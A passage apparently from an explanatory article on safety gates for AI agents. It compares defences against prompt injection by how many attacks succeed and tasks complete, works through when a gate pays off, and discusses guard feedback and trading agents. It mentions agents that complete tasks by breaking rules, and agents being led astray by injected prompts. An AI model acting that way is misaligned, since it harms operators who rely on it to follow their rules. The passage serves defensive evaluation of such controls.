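| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 76.9% |
| Progent | 6.1% | 76.9% |
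| DRIFT | 5.1% | 41.5% |
| Firewall | 4.9% | 64.3% |
| Sentinel | 4.4% | 14.6% |
| GuardAgent | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Pan and colleagues' system | 1.4% | 76.4% |

GuardAgent, which uses a second agent to check for unsafe behaviour, stopped as many attacks as the system with a shared budget, but it reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third. The shared budget barely reduced that number here, but Pan and colleagues found that a smaller budget blocked more legitimate work as well as more attacks.

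Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are and how much damage they do. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a gate blocks 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the others. It prevents 9 harmful actions and blocks about 50 harmless ones. The gate is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than about 5.5 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That is likely for a mistaken bank transfer but not for an unnecessary web search.

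An agent can complete more legitimate tasks if it learns why the gate blocked an action and can try something else. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a trained guard that reads the earlier steps, judges each tool call before it runs and gives the agent feedback. Under prompt injection attacks, the guard and its feedback cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks by about 10%.

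A drop in success rate can also overstate how much useful work a gate prevents. If an agent had been completing some tasks by breaking the rules, blocking those violations lowers its success rate without losing any work the operator wanted. *The Verifier Tax*, by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, therefore counts safe and unsafe successes separately in its study of agents that handle airline and retail customers.

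Evidence of this kind is scarce for trading agents. Xia and colleagues found 80 systems that researchers had tested in real or simulated markets, but concluded that risk mechanisms were "rarely isolated in empirical evaluation". When a system with a gate makes money, the profit could come from the forecasts, the gate or a rising market. Running the same agent with and without the gate would show whether the gate helps. A third run, in which the gate judged each order separately, would show how much of the benefit comes from counting the orders together.
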